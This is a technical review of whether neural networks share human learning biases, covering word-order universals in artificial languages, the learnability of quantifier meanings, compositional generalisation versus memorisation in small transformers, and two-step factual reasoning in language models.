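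Arzt and colleagues extended the design to 192 languages, covering all six orders of subject, object and verb, and trained small GPT-2-style transformers on them. Perplexity tended to rise with the number of head-first settings, so these transformers preferred head-last order to head-first order. If they had preferred consistency, perplexity would have been lowest for languages with all head-first or all head-last settings and highest for evenly mixed ones. The position of the relative clause had the largest effect. Putting it before the noun lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points, although natural languages that put it after the noun outnumber the others by about four to one.

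Some of the preferences changed with the amount of training. With 5 megabytes of text, SOV was the easiest of the six basic orders. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest and SVO, the English order, was hardest. In languages with the subject before the verb, head-first settings had an advantage of up to 28 points at the start of training, but it reversed within 100 steps.

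These results are evidence against a strong preference for harmonic languages, but they are a weak test of Input Generalisation. A learner who sets each of the six switches separately needs six bits to record them, while one who uses a single direction for everything needs one. The five-bit difference is smaller than the roughly 5.3 bits (log₂40) needed to encode a single word at a perplexity of 40. After thousands of sentences that reveal every switch, a learner with Input Generalisation would have almost no advantage on a harmonic language. Any advantage should appear early, while some settings are still unknown.

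One result fits this expectation. Arzt and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2026) altered English and Japanese text to break five of the linguist Joseph Greenberg's word-order generalisations, such as the tendency of SOV languages to use postpositions, which come after the noun. Language models learned the inconsistent versions more slowly, but eventually performed about as well on them. This is the best evidence here for a harmonic preference in networks, but it doesn't show that a network would extend a head order to a construction it has never seen.

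Altered natural text also preserves connections between word meanings, which the artificial languages lack. In those languages, a verb such as "eat" can take any noun as its subject or object, and only how common a noun is affects how often it appears in either role. To see how much this matters, Arzt and colleagues compared their results with models of the same general design, each trained on one of 68 natural languages. With 5 megabytes of text per language, SVO and SOV languages were equally difficult. With a gigabyte, the models needed 1.32 bits per character of the equivalent English text for the typical SVO language and 1.45 for the typical SOV language. The gap kept growing with the amount of data even after the team allowed for differences in word structure and in the sources of the text. They attribute it mainly to the quality of the training data, since the languages with the most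 and best text tend to be SVO. The head-last preference of transformers on artificial languages did not determine which natural languages were easy for them to model.

### Limited memory and longer sentences

People have limited memory for unfinished phrases, which could be why some word orders are common and others rare. In *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 23 types of model on 64 artificial languages like White and Cotterell's. They measured how closely each model's perplexities matched how common the same word orders are in 1,616 natural languages.

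Some of the models predicted the grammatical structure of a sentence as well as its words, using one of two parsing strategies. A top-down parser starts a phrase before reading any of its words, while a left-corner parser starts it only after completing the phrase's first part. Left-corner parsing is more demanding when one clause sits in the middle of another, as often happens in languages with mixed head orders. A learner that parses this way could therefore prefer harmonic languages even without any principle about reusing features.

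Models with left-corner parsing matched the frequencies of natural word orders significantly better. Limiting a model's memory also improved the match in most designs. The match was closest among languages that had the same order of subject, object and verb and differed only in the other switches. No model reproduced the ranking of the basic orders, in which SOV is most common, followed by SVO, VOS and OVS.

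The models that predicted structure were trained with the correct structure of every sentence, like the tree-shaped network that McCoy and colleagues used for questions. Their success shows that a learner that parses this way would favour common word orders, but not that gradient descent would discover this way of parsing from words alone. Kuribayashi and colleagues also warn that their version of left-corner parsing may itself favour head-last order.

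El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, trained transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks on 96 artificial languages, giving them only the words. Simple recurrent networks have the most limited memory of the three. Training sentences had 3 to 8 words, and the long test sentences had 11 to 20. The table gives average perplexities for each basic word order.

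| Order | Estimated share of natural languages | Simple network: short / long | LSTM: short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 40.4 / 91.8 | 38.7 / 131.9 |
| SVO | 23% | 40.6 / 93.2 | 38.7 / 160.7 |
| VSO | 12% | 40.1 / 109.0 | 39.1 / 180.9 |
| VOS | 5% | 39.7 / 114.2 | 38.5 / 207.5 |
| OSV | 4% | 41.0 / 94.6 | 38.8 / 141.5 |
| OVS | 1% | 39.7 / 118.0 | 38.4 / 205.5 |

Word order made little difference to the simple network or the LSTM on short sentences, but common orders were usually easier for both on long ones. Across all 96 languages, the correlation between perplexity and word-order frequency went from 0.13 on short sentences to −0.43 on long ones for the simple network, and from −0.14 to −0.33 for the LSTM. A negative correlation means that common orders are easier. For the transformer, the correlation was −0.28 on short sentences and weaker on longer ones.

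El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that limited memory creates a bias towards the word orders that human languages use. The evidence is moderate, since a correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. A further test, with one relative clause nested inside another, showed no significant correlation for any of the networks. The table also suggests that much of the match comes from the position of the subject. All three orders with the subject before the verb are easier on long sentences, including the rare OSV. This resembles human languages, but it has little to do with using one head order throughout.

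### Three properties of quantifiers

Human languages also resemble each other in what their words mean, and here networks match people more closely. A determiner such as "every" or "most" combines with a noun and relates two sets. In "Every dot is red", set A contains the dots and set B contains the red things. Linguists call the relation a quantifier. There are vast numbers of possible quantifiers, but the simple determiners of natural languages seem to share several properties, three of which matter here:

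- **Monotone:** "at least four" is monotone because adding members to B never makes a true sentence false. If at least four students own a red bike, at least four own a bike. "At most three" is also monotone, because removing members from B never makes a true sentence false. "An even number of" is not monotone in either direction.
- **Quantitative:** "at least three" is quantitative because only the numbers of things in and outside the two sets matter. "The first three" is not, because reordering a queue can change whether the first three people in it are tall.
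- **Conservative:** "every" is conservative because only members of A matter. "Every student passed" means the same as "Every student is a student who passed". An invented determiner "equi", where "equi students passed" means that the number of students equals the number of people who passed, is not conservative.

The conservativity of quantifiers has nothing to do with computational conservatism. It is a property of certain meanings, not a strategy for learning them.

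The word "only" looks like an exception to the third property, since "only dogs bark" depends on whether anything other than dogs barks. Many linguists reply that "only" is not a determiner, because it can also attach to other kinds of phrase.

### Monotone and quantitative meanings

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) proposes that languages share such properties because meanings that have them are easier to learn. The paper uses networks to measure ease of learning because a network starts without a language, whereas an adult who meets a new determiner may assume it resembles familiar ones.

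In experiments from 2019, an LSTM received a label for a new quantifier and a sequence of objects, and was trained to predict whether the quantifier was true of the sequence. The LSTM learned two quantifiers at a time, and the researchers recorded how soon it reached 95% accuracy on new examples for each. Over 30 runs, it regularly learned "at least 4" before "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone. "At most 3" had the same advantage. In similar tests, the LSTM learned "at least 3" faster than "the first 3" or "the last 3".

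A few hand-picked pairs could be unrepresentative, so Christopher Haberland and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) used a formal grammar to generate a much wider range of quantifiers. They also treated monotonicity as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no property, measuring how much information the closest monotone quantifier gives about each quantifier. The more monotone a quantifier was, the more easily networks learned it.

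Description length is a rival explanation. In a formal language of basic set operations, van de Pol and colleagues (2023) found that monotone, quantitative and conservative quantifiers have shorter descriptions on average than other quantifiers. But in a later analysis of Haberland's data, ease of learning predicted the degree of monotonicity better than description length did, and explained variation that description length did not. So the meanings that networks learn most easily are not simply those with the shortest descriptions, at least when the descriptions use these operations. The two measures still overlap, since Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) found that networks have more difficulty with logical concepts that take longer to describe.

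People show similar preferences. In a large experiment by Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), adults learned "at least 3" better than "an even number". They also learned it better than "the first 3" and "the last 3", though that advantage was less robust after accounting for differences in learning strategy. Many participants tried to match the new word to one they knew, but the advantages remained among those who picked the wrong word or learned without an explicit strategy. Knowledge of human determiners cannot explain why baboons also learned monotone rules more easily than rules with gaps, such as "few or many but not a medium number" (Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues, 2019).

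Networks have a comparable preference for colour words that name convex regions of colour space. A region is convex if every colour on the straight line between any two of its members also belongs to it, and the colour words of natural languages mostly name such regions. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated artificial systems of seven colour words. For each word's region, they measured the fraction it filled of the smallest convex region containing it, and they averaged these fractions to score the system's convexity. Networks learned the more convex systems more accurately.

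A preference in individual learners does not by itself explain why languages have a property. In a 2021 simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, ten networks in each generation learned a quantifier from examples judged by the previous generation. The first generation had random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone. Over 300 generations, small errors accumulated in one direction, and in many versions of the simulation the quantifiers became almost completely monotone.

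### Conservative meanings

Networks show no such preference for conservative quantifiers. In the usual comparison, LSTMs learn "not all", which is conservative, as fast as "not only", which is not. If "gleeb" means "not all", then "gleeb of the circles are red" is true when some circle is not red. If it means "not only", the sentence is true when something other than a circle is red.

The researchers' encoding of the objects made this result likely. Each object was a list of four numbers that showed whether it belonged to A only, B only, both or neither. "Not all" depends on whether any object is in A only, and "not only" on whether any is in B only. Swapping two positions in the list turns one task into the other, so a network that starts with random weights should learn both equally easily.

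Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity*, asked whether experience could create the preference for conservative determiners. Children hear only conservative determiners, so they might learn to ignore objects outside A. They trained LSTMs on six quantifiers at a time, with 750 examples each of "all" and "only" and 6,000 each of four others. The four others were all conservative in one condition, all non-conservative in another, and mixed in the remaining three. Final accuracy averaged 91.17% for "all" and 91.16% for "only", and neither differed significantly across conditions. The networks may have learned each quantifier separately, since each had its own label and nothing in the input marked them as words of the same type.

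Clearly marking a new word as a determiner seems to matter for people. Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz taught "gleeb" to 20 children aged four and five, using five training examples each. The children had some success learning the meaning "not all", but none showed that they had learned "not only". Spenader and de Villiers (2019) failed to replicate this advantage in children or adults, but both experiments were small. In a larger study by Ramotowska and colleagues, the phrase "gleeb of the circles" clearly marked the word as a determiner. Adults learned "not all" much better than "not only", which only a handful learned above chance. An earlier experiment by Ramotowska without this phrase found no difference.

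If the same meaning becomes harder when the grammar marks its word as a determiner, the difficulty probably lies in how determiners combine with other words. Carcassi (2026), in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics*, proposes a mechanism. Three determiners could have these meanings, where |A| is the number of members of A and A ∩ B contains the members that A and B share:

- every: |A ∩ B| = |A|
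- some: |A ∩ B| > 0
- no: |A ∩ B| = 0

Each definition repeats A ∩ B. A language could instead have one general rule that replaces B with A ∩ B before the determiner applies. "Every" could then be defined as |B| = |A|, "some" as |B| > 0, and "no" as |B| = 0. Every determiner that uses the rule is automatically conservative.

This generalisation is composed because the determiner applies to the output of the first rule. It makes the system shorter to describe, and the reduction grows with the number of determiners. Carcassi models possible languages by their complexity and how accurately they let people communicate, and finds that the languages that best balance the two use such a rule. The model shows how composition could simplify a whole vocabulary by more than the complexity it adds, but it does not train a learner by gradient descent, so it does not show whether a network would learn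 the rule.

### Shared biases or convenient set-ups?

Biberauer's co-author Ian Roberts argued in a 2023 essay with Noam Chomsky and Jeffrey Watumull that language models can learn human languages and impossible ones alike, and so cannot distinguish between them. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) answered with experiments in which GPT-2 had more difficulty with versions of English whose structure they had disrupted. According to Arzt and colleagues, Ziv and colleagues (2026) found that this result does not hold across a sample of nine languages.

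Where networks and people share a preference, they may have it for different reasons. Networks may favour functions whose answer rarely changes when a single input changes. "An even number of the dots are red" is the PARITY problem, which transformers fail to learn because changing any one dot to or from red changes the answer. The answer for "at least four" changes only when the count moves between three and four, while the answer for "at least six or at most two" changes at two points. Convex colour regions also tend to have short boundaries, so few small changes in colour cross them. A preference for such functions could explain several of the results, though the networks in these experiments were not transformers, and Kövér and colleagues' proof about PARITY does not cover them. For word order, networks and people could share a preference because both have difficulty keeping track of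 distant words.

But some matches may depend on the researcher's choice of network and input. Word order made almost no difference to White and Cotterell's LSTMs, but it did affect their transformers. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that transformers favour head-last languages and LSTMs favour head-first ones. The ranking of basic orders in Arzt and colleagues' experiments changed when the text doubled in size, and changed again with natural languages. The lack of a preference for conservative quantifiers depends at least partly on the four-number encoding.

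Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that an explanation based on learning is more credible if it holds across different networks and applies to several kinds of word. By that standard, the preference for monotone meanings is well supported, especially since adults and baboons share it. The evidence for a preference for one head order is much weaker.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take a middle position, treating language models as sources of hypotheses about how people learn language, not as replacements for linguistic theory. Some of their critics reply that a model can match human behaviour while working in a completely different way. This objection is less serious for explanations of why languages share certain meanings, because a learning bias can shape a language over generations whatever mechanism produces it. It is more serious for Input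 Generalisation, which is a claim about how a child arrives at a rule. For example, a network could learn harmonic languages faster because it has trouble relating words that are far apart, without ever reusing a feature.

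## Composing functions or memorising pairs in small transformers

Arithmetic makes it easier to tell whether a network reuses a rule, because the researcher knows which operations produced every answer. In the usual experiment, researchers train a network on most of the possible pairs of a few simple operations and then test it on a pair it has never seen. A network that had only memorised a table of answers would have no entry for that pair.

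### A pair with two plausible answers

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used four operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Each input contains a number followed by two operations, along with other numbers the network has to ignore. The answer to "23 a b" is (23 + 5) + 1 = 29. Of the 16 ordered pairs of operations, the team gave normal answers for 14 and altered answers for "c d", and left out "d c".

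Applying c and then d should subtract 10, but in the training data "c d" always subtracted 6. Given the test question "50 d c", a composing network computes 50 − 8 = 42 and then 42 − 2 = 40. A network that stores pairs, and treats "d c" as the same pair as "c d", gives 50 − 6 = 44. If "c d" had subtracted 10 in training, both networks would give 40 and we could not distinguish them by their answers.

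The answer 44 is reasonable, because reversing two additions or subtractions doesn't normally change the result, and it makes no difference in the five other mirrored pairs in the training data, such as "a b" and "b a". The pair-storing rule covers the unseen pair "d c" directly, without working out 42. It needs ten entries, four for repeated operations such as "a a" and six for mixed pairs. The composed account is shorter, since it needs only the four operations and an exception for "c d". Storing all 15 training pairs separately would take the most entries and still provide none for "d c".

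### Smaller initial weights favour composition

Zhang and colleagues found that which answer a transformer learned depended on the size of its initial weights. They drew these weights from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. Transformers that started with small weights tended to learn the composed answer. Those with larger weights tended to learn the mirrored one, in some settings with nearly 100% accuracy. When the weights were larger still and the network had many layers, it did poorly even on pairs from the training data.

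These are best-case accuracies for each setting. The team trained every network with nine learning rates (step sizes for gradient descent), kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, and averaged over three random seeds. A single run with an arbitrary learning rate might give a less clear-cut result. The same trend appeared when the team used the GPT-2 design and repeated the experiment four times.

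The two kinds of network also differed internally. In a two-layer network that gave the mirrored answer, the first layer merged the two operations and the second added the number. "C d" and "d c" had almost the same representation after the first layer, so the network could not treat them differently later. In a network that gave the composed answer, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second combined the results.

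The composing network also had similar internal vectors for inputs with the same result. For example, "36 c c" and "30 b b" both come to 32, and their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In the mirroring network, the vectors for such inputs had little in common, which suggests that its last layer had to memorise the answer for each input.

This is good evidence that the composing network learned separate operations, but weaker evidence that it fed the output of one into the other. The first layer could compute 50 − 8 = 42 and 50 − 2 = 48 side by side, and the second could then add the results and subtract the original 50 to get 40. This shortcut works because every operation is an addition or a subtraction, and it generalises to new pairs as well as a composed rule does.

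### Withholding both orders

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed the altered answers and withheld both "c d" and "d c". Nothing in the training data then contradicted composition. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, they found three outcomes:

| γ | Standard deviation of initial weights, for 400 inputs | Familiar pairs in new inputs | Unseen pairs |
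|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | Good | Good |

In the middle outcome, networks with smaller weights mostly gave the same wrong answer to "c d" and "d c", so they had learned that order doesn't matter without learning the operations. Networks with larger weights treated the two orders as unrelated.

Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights. The team calls the combination complexity control. They measured complexity by the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A stable rank of 1 means the matrix responds to a single direction. The stable rank fell from the first outcome in the table to the third, so the networks that composed also had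 the simplest weights by this measure.

A further experiment tested whether these networks relied on shared operations while learning. The team changed the answers for more and more pairs so that they no longer followed from the four operations. As the number of exceptions grew, networks with small initial weights took longer to fit the training data, while networks with larger initial weights took about the same time. This would be expected if only the networks with small initial weights relied on shared operations, because memorising pairs takes no longer when some answers break the pattern.

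The advantage of small weights extended to some harder tasks. SCAN is a set of artificial commands that networks translate into actions. In one SCAN test, networks saw "turn left" only on its own during training, then had to translate longer commands that contained it. Networks with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better at every amount of training data. On COGS, which tests the interpretation of English-like sentences, both kinds of network exceeded 99% on familiar structures, but those with small weights did much better on new combinations. The team examined internal mechanisms only in small networks on artificial data, so it is less certain that composition explains these improvements.

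### When weight decay makes a difference

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used a task that rules out the arithmetic shortcut. Each of the eight operations is a random rearrangement of 16 symbols. If the first operation turns symbol 3 into symbol 9 and the second turns 9 into 4, the answer for 3 is 4. The order of the two operations usually matters, and there is no total to add up. The network trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and is tested on the other 19.

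Small two-layer transformers trained without weight decay averaged 15% accuracy on the unseen pairs, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 16 symbols. With constant weight decay, they averaged 91%. For most initial scales, a constant strength of 0.001 worked well, but 0.003 or more reduced accuracy to the level of networks without weight decay.

Ali then applied weight decay for only a quarter of training, at four times the strength to keep the total the same. Applying it in the second quarter gave 93%, in the last quarter 74%, and in the first quarter 15%, which was no better than training without it. Ali concludes that weight decay at the start has no effect because the network has not yet begun to separate the two solutions.

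A finer test makes this explanation doubtful. Moving the early window from steps 0–5,000 to steps 100–5,100 raised the average accuracy from 15% to 61%, and starting it at step 400 raised the average to 93%. That last window shares 4,600 of its 5,000 steps with the one that failed, so weight decay early in training can't be useless in general. Perhaps strong weight decay does harm in the first few hundred steps, which would fit the failure of strong constant weight decay. Each average comes from only three or four runs, so it is uncertain exactly how late the window must start to avoid the failure.

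Ali also disputes that smaller initial weights are always better. All 12 runs scored at least 84% when the standard deviation of the initial weights was 1.1/√d, but only 8 of 12 exceeded 50% when it was 0.5/√d. Zhang and colleagues' networks composed best at about a sixth of 1/√d. The studies don't directly conflict, because they used different operations, network sizes and learning rates, but the best initial scale evidently doesn't transfer between tasks. On a SCAN test with the command "jump", Ali's transformers failed to compose under every weight decay schedule tested.

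### An earlier verdict that transformers memorise

Before these experiments, transformers had appeared strongly biased towards memorising. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks to translate 40 input symbols into 40 output symbols. The training data also paired the modifier "thrice" with 6, 24 or 36 of the input symbols, and the correct output was then the translation repeated three times. The test paired "thrice" with the remaining symbols. A network that composes would translate the symbol and repeat the result, while one that maps symbols directly to their translations would ignore "thrice" and give the translation once.

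Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared recurrent networks (LSTMs), transformers, and convolutional networks, which process short stretches of neighbouring symbols. Many runs followed neither rule perfectly, so counting perfect runs often revealed no preference. They therefore also measured how unlikely each continuation was under the network's predictions.

The researchers first trained the network on the original examples. They then revealed the test answers given by one rule, one at a time, and retrained the network after each. Each answer received a score of −ln p nats, where p is the probability the network had assigned to it before it was revealed. An answer with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. The sum of the scores is the description length of the continuation for that network. A low sum means that the network either assigned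 high probabilities to the rule's answers from the start or began to do so after training on a few of them.

| Learner | 6 "thrice" examples: composed / direct | 24 examples: composed / direct | 36 examples: composed / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 660 / 164 | 263 / 158 | 62 / 71 |
| Convolutional network | 132 / 30 | 14 / 85 | 1.4 / 50 |
| Transformer | 1,235 / 54 | 586 / 26 | 148 / 6 |

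The number of test answers varies between columns, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. All three designs favoured the direct rule after 6 examples. After 36, the convolutional network strongly favoured the composed rule and the LSTM favoured it less strongly, but the transformer still favoured the direct rule. Of 100 transformers trained on 36 examples, 82 ignored "thrice" on every test item, while 75 of 100 convolutional networks used the composed rule every time.

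In an ordinary grammar, the composed account would be much shorter than the direct one. It needs 40 translations and one rule for "thrice", while the direct account replaces that rule with a list of the 36 tripled outputs from training. The transformers therefore did not learn the shorter grammar, even with plenty of evidence for it.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni nevertheless conclude that learners tend to follow the alternative with the shorter description. This is nearly true by definition, because they measured description length with the learner itself. If a network learns the direct rule easily, that rule will score low on the measure, however long it is when written down. In this report's terms, the measure is closer to reachability than to description length.

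The team reported that changing the size of the networks or the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings. Zhang and colleagues and Ali instead changed the initial weights and weight decay, which mattered far more for composition. None of these results shows that changing the initial weights or weight decay would reverse the transformers' choice on the "thrice" task. Together, they show that a preference can survive many changes in design without being a fixed property of transformers.

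### Why compositional mappings can be easier to learn

Other researchers have studied which mappings gradient descent learns fastest. In *Understanding Simplicity Bias Towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study bijections, mappings that pair every input with a different output and leave no output unused. They show that compositional mappings have the shortest codes of all bijections, and argue that gradient descent usually has an intrinsic bias towards such simple mappings.

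Naming coloured shapes illustrates the difference in code length. Suppose there are 10 colours, 10 shapes and 100 two-letter names. There are 100! ways to give each coloured shape its own name, so specifying an arbitrary assignment takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. A compositional assignment uses one letter for the colour and the other for the shape. Specifying it takes log₂(10! × 10! × 2), or about 45 bits, where the factor of 2 covers whether the colour or the shape comes first.

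The difference between compositional and arbitrary naming systems could also affect how fast a network learns. A training step that improves the name of a red circle will usually change the names of other red objects too. In a compositional system this change tends to help, because the names of all red objects share a letter, whereas in an arbitrary system it is as likely to do harm. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces this idea to earlier work on iterated learning, in which each network learns from the previous one's output. Compositional systems are faster to learn, so they become more common with every generation. *The Neural Race Reduction* similarly describes training as a race that favours representations shared between tasks.

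This is compatible with Ali's mathematical model, in which memorisation grows faster than composition when the initial weights are small. Ren and Sutherland compare compositional data with arbitrary data, whereas Ali compares two ways of fitting the same compositional data, in a simplified network that has a separate set of weights for memorising each pair. A network can learn compositional data faster than arbitrary data and still begin by memorising both.

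Faster learning on compositional data therefore doesn't show what a network will do with an ambiguous training set. The slower learning that Zhang and colleagues found when they added exceptions supports Ren and Sutherland's claim, but only for networks with small initial weights.

### Training a network to compose

If a preference for composition depends on how training starts, a network might learn that preference from earlier training. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2023 with meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a transformer on many small invented languages instead of one.

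Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) describe the method in detail in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Each language has four words for coloured discs and three for operations, such as repeating or reordering discs. The network receives a set of examples and a question as one long input. The examples might show that "dax", "fep" and "kiki" each stand for one disc, and that "dax blicket" and "fep blicket" stand for three discs of the same colour. The question could be "kiki blicket". In the next language, "blicket" may mean something else or name a colour. The network therefore cannot rely on a table of fixed word meanings and has to work out the operations from the examples.

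Lake and Baroni reported that their network matched or exceeded people's ability to combine known parts in new ways. They presented this as an answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and that neural networks don't explain why. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended Lake and Baroni's training method to spatial puzzles.

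Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the 200 validation languages were. Ignoring differences in wording and colour, they found that 179 of them used a combination of operations that also occurred among the 100,000 training languages. The network could therefore have memorised combinations of operations and used the examples only to identify which words stood for which operations. It also made mistakes that are hard to reconcile with reliable composition. On its three worst languages it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly, and in one of these it regularly treated a word for "twice" as "thrice".

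Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new questions using the operations from Lake and Baroni's main test, and repeated each question with every assignment of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the other 24. On one question, its accuracy was 62% when the colour that had appeared only in isolation was green, and 16% when it was yellow. A learner that applied an operation regardless of its input would be equally accurate in both cases.

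The network's sharpest limit was in learning new words for repetition. In training, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating a disc within that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers, but not for repeating it nine times or leaving it as it was. New networks trained without operations that produced four discs did not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though their training included both shorter and longer repetitions.

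Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. The words in a few of the questions can be grouped in two ways, and some of the network's wrong answers follow from the unintended grouping. Neither Lake and Baroni nor Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the new questions to people, who might also struggle with some of them. But it is hard to imagine a person learning "three times" and "five times" from examples and not "four times".

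Training can therefore give a transformer a tendency to compose, but the tendency covers little beyond the operations it trained on. It also differs in kind from the other biases in this section, because Lake and Baroni's network does not change its weights when it is given a new language. Their result concerns how the network uses examples in its input, not which rule gradient descent would find in new training data. Other forms of meta-learning, which adjust the initial weights so that later training goes better, would be a more direct way to train a bias in gradient descent.

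Examples in the input can help a network compose without this special training. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports that transformers combined separately learned pieces of knowledge poorly without examples, but did better when the input included a few worked examples with the steps in order.

### A preference that changes with the settings

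These results are difficult to reconcile with a fixed preference for rules that need no composition. In Ali's experiments, switching on weight decay raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 15% to 91%, while the design, the training pairs and the candidate rules stayed the same. The description length of each rule, written as a grammar, and the number of steps in each derivation were also the same in both cases, so reachability can explain the change in outcome but these two measures cannot.

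A fixed preference for composition doesn't fit the evidence either. Transformers with standard settings ignored "thrice" after 36 examples of its use, and Zhang and colleagues' networks often composed functions only when their initial weights were much smaller than usual. A child guided by Feature Economy would postulate four operations instead of ten pairs whatever the starting point, but a transformer learns the operations only under some conditions, which researchers have so far found by trial and error.

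Zhang and colleagues warn that settings that encourage composition could weaken a network's ability to memorise, by strengthening its preference for general rules. Their task hardly tests this, because its four arithmetic operations take little memory. This risk matters more for questions such as who Bob's mother's boss is, where a network has to memorise thousands of arbitrary facts before it can compose them.

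## Two-step questions about facts learned in training

Two-step questions test whether a language model can combine facts it memorised separately. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Researchers ask where Russ's spouse was born, and the model has to answer at once, without writing "Hay" first. Hay is the bridge, the intermediate result that connects the two facts.

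### Composing, remembering and guessing

Asked where Russ's spouse was born, a model that composes finds that the spouse is Hay and then looks up Hay's birthplace. A model can also answer correctly without composing, either by recalling a training document that stated where Russ's spouse was born or by guessing from associations between words. For example, a model that answers "Helsinki" when asked where a Finnish politician's wife was born will sometimes be right without knowing who she is.

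For real people, these routes are hard to separate. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested for each step separately. They checked whether a model given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" internally recalls Stevie Wonder, and then whether it uses stored information about his mother. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best of the older models it tested scored 80% when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year.

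According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had both internal pathways that composed facts and others that were shortcuts. Many researchers therefore use invented facts, which cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data.

### Composition that arrives late

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on a random knowledge graph, a set of entities joined by labelled links. One version had 2,000 entities, each with 20 links to others, which gives 40,000 one-step facts. The training data contained all of these facts and a random sample of the two-step facts that follow from 38,000 of them. The other 2,000 (5%) were never used in two-step training examples.

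The ratio φ is the number of two-step facts in training divided by the number of one-step facts available for composition. At φ = 7.2, the training set contained about 274,000 two-step facts. The highest possible ratio was about 19, because each one-step fact could be followed by about 19 others.

After roughly 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training data right but had never scored above 9.2% on unseen two-step questions. With around 50 times as much training, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Murty and colleagues also found it with English questions.

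A higher ratio φ shortened the delay. With φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ at 9 made little difference, so the delay depended on how often each fact took part in a composition, not on the total amount of data.

To see what changed inside the network, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also decoded the states into words. The bridge was already present in the fifth of the network's eight layers when the delay began, but at that point replacing this state had little effect on the answer. This suggests that the network was mostly answering from memory. As accuracy on unseen questions rose, the answer came to depend on this state. In the finished circuit, the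 lower layers look up the first fact, and the layers above the fifth use the bridge to look up the second.

Whether a bridge can be decoded is therefore weak evidence of whether a network composes. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the bridge from their networks' internal states. The classifiers worked no better on networks that composed than on networks that memorised, although the two kinds of network clearly differed on held-out questions.

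Wang and colleagues explain the late change by how much each solution stores. If there are A one-step facts, a network that memorises everything stores about (1 + φ)A facts. A network that composes stores at most 2A, because it keeps every one-step fact in its lower layers and repeats in its upper layers only those used as second steps. At φ = 7.2, memorising takes 8.2A and composing at most 2A. Gradient descent finds the memorised solution first, but weight decay then favours the one that needs less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner.

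### Facts missing from the upper layers

The reserved facts gave a completely different result. On questions that combined two of them, accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps.

Suppose that "Bob's mother is Ann" and "Ann's boss is Mary" are both reserved facts. The network learns each one and stores it in the lower layers. When asked for Bob's mother's boss, it gets the first step right. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the fifth layer contained the right bridge and the right second relation. The upper layers then need the fact about Ann's boss, but they hold only facts that served as a second step in training. Gradient descent never stored this fact there because doing so would not have reduced the error on any training example.

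Johnston and colleagues, whose networks failed in the same way, also tested networks that wrote the bridge before the answer. The written bridge is fed back in at the bottom layer, so the network can use the same stored facts for both steps. As expected, the amount these networks learned was consistent with storing each fact once rather than twice. Their success with held-out facts still varied between training runs, so storing each fact once made generalisation possible but did not guarantee it.

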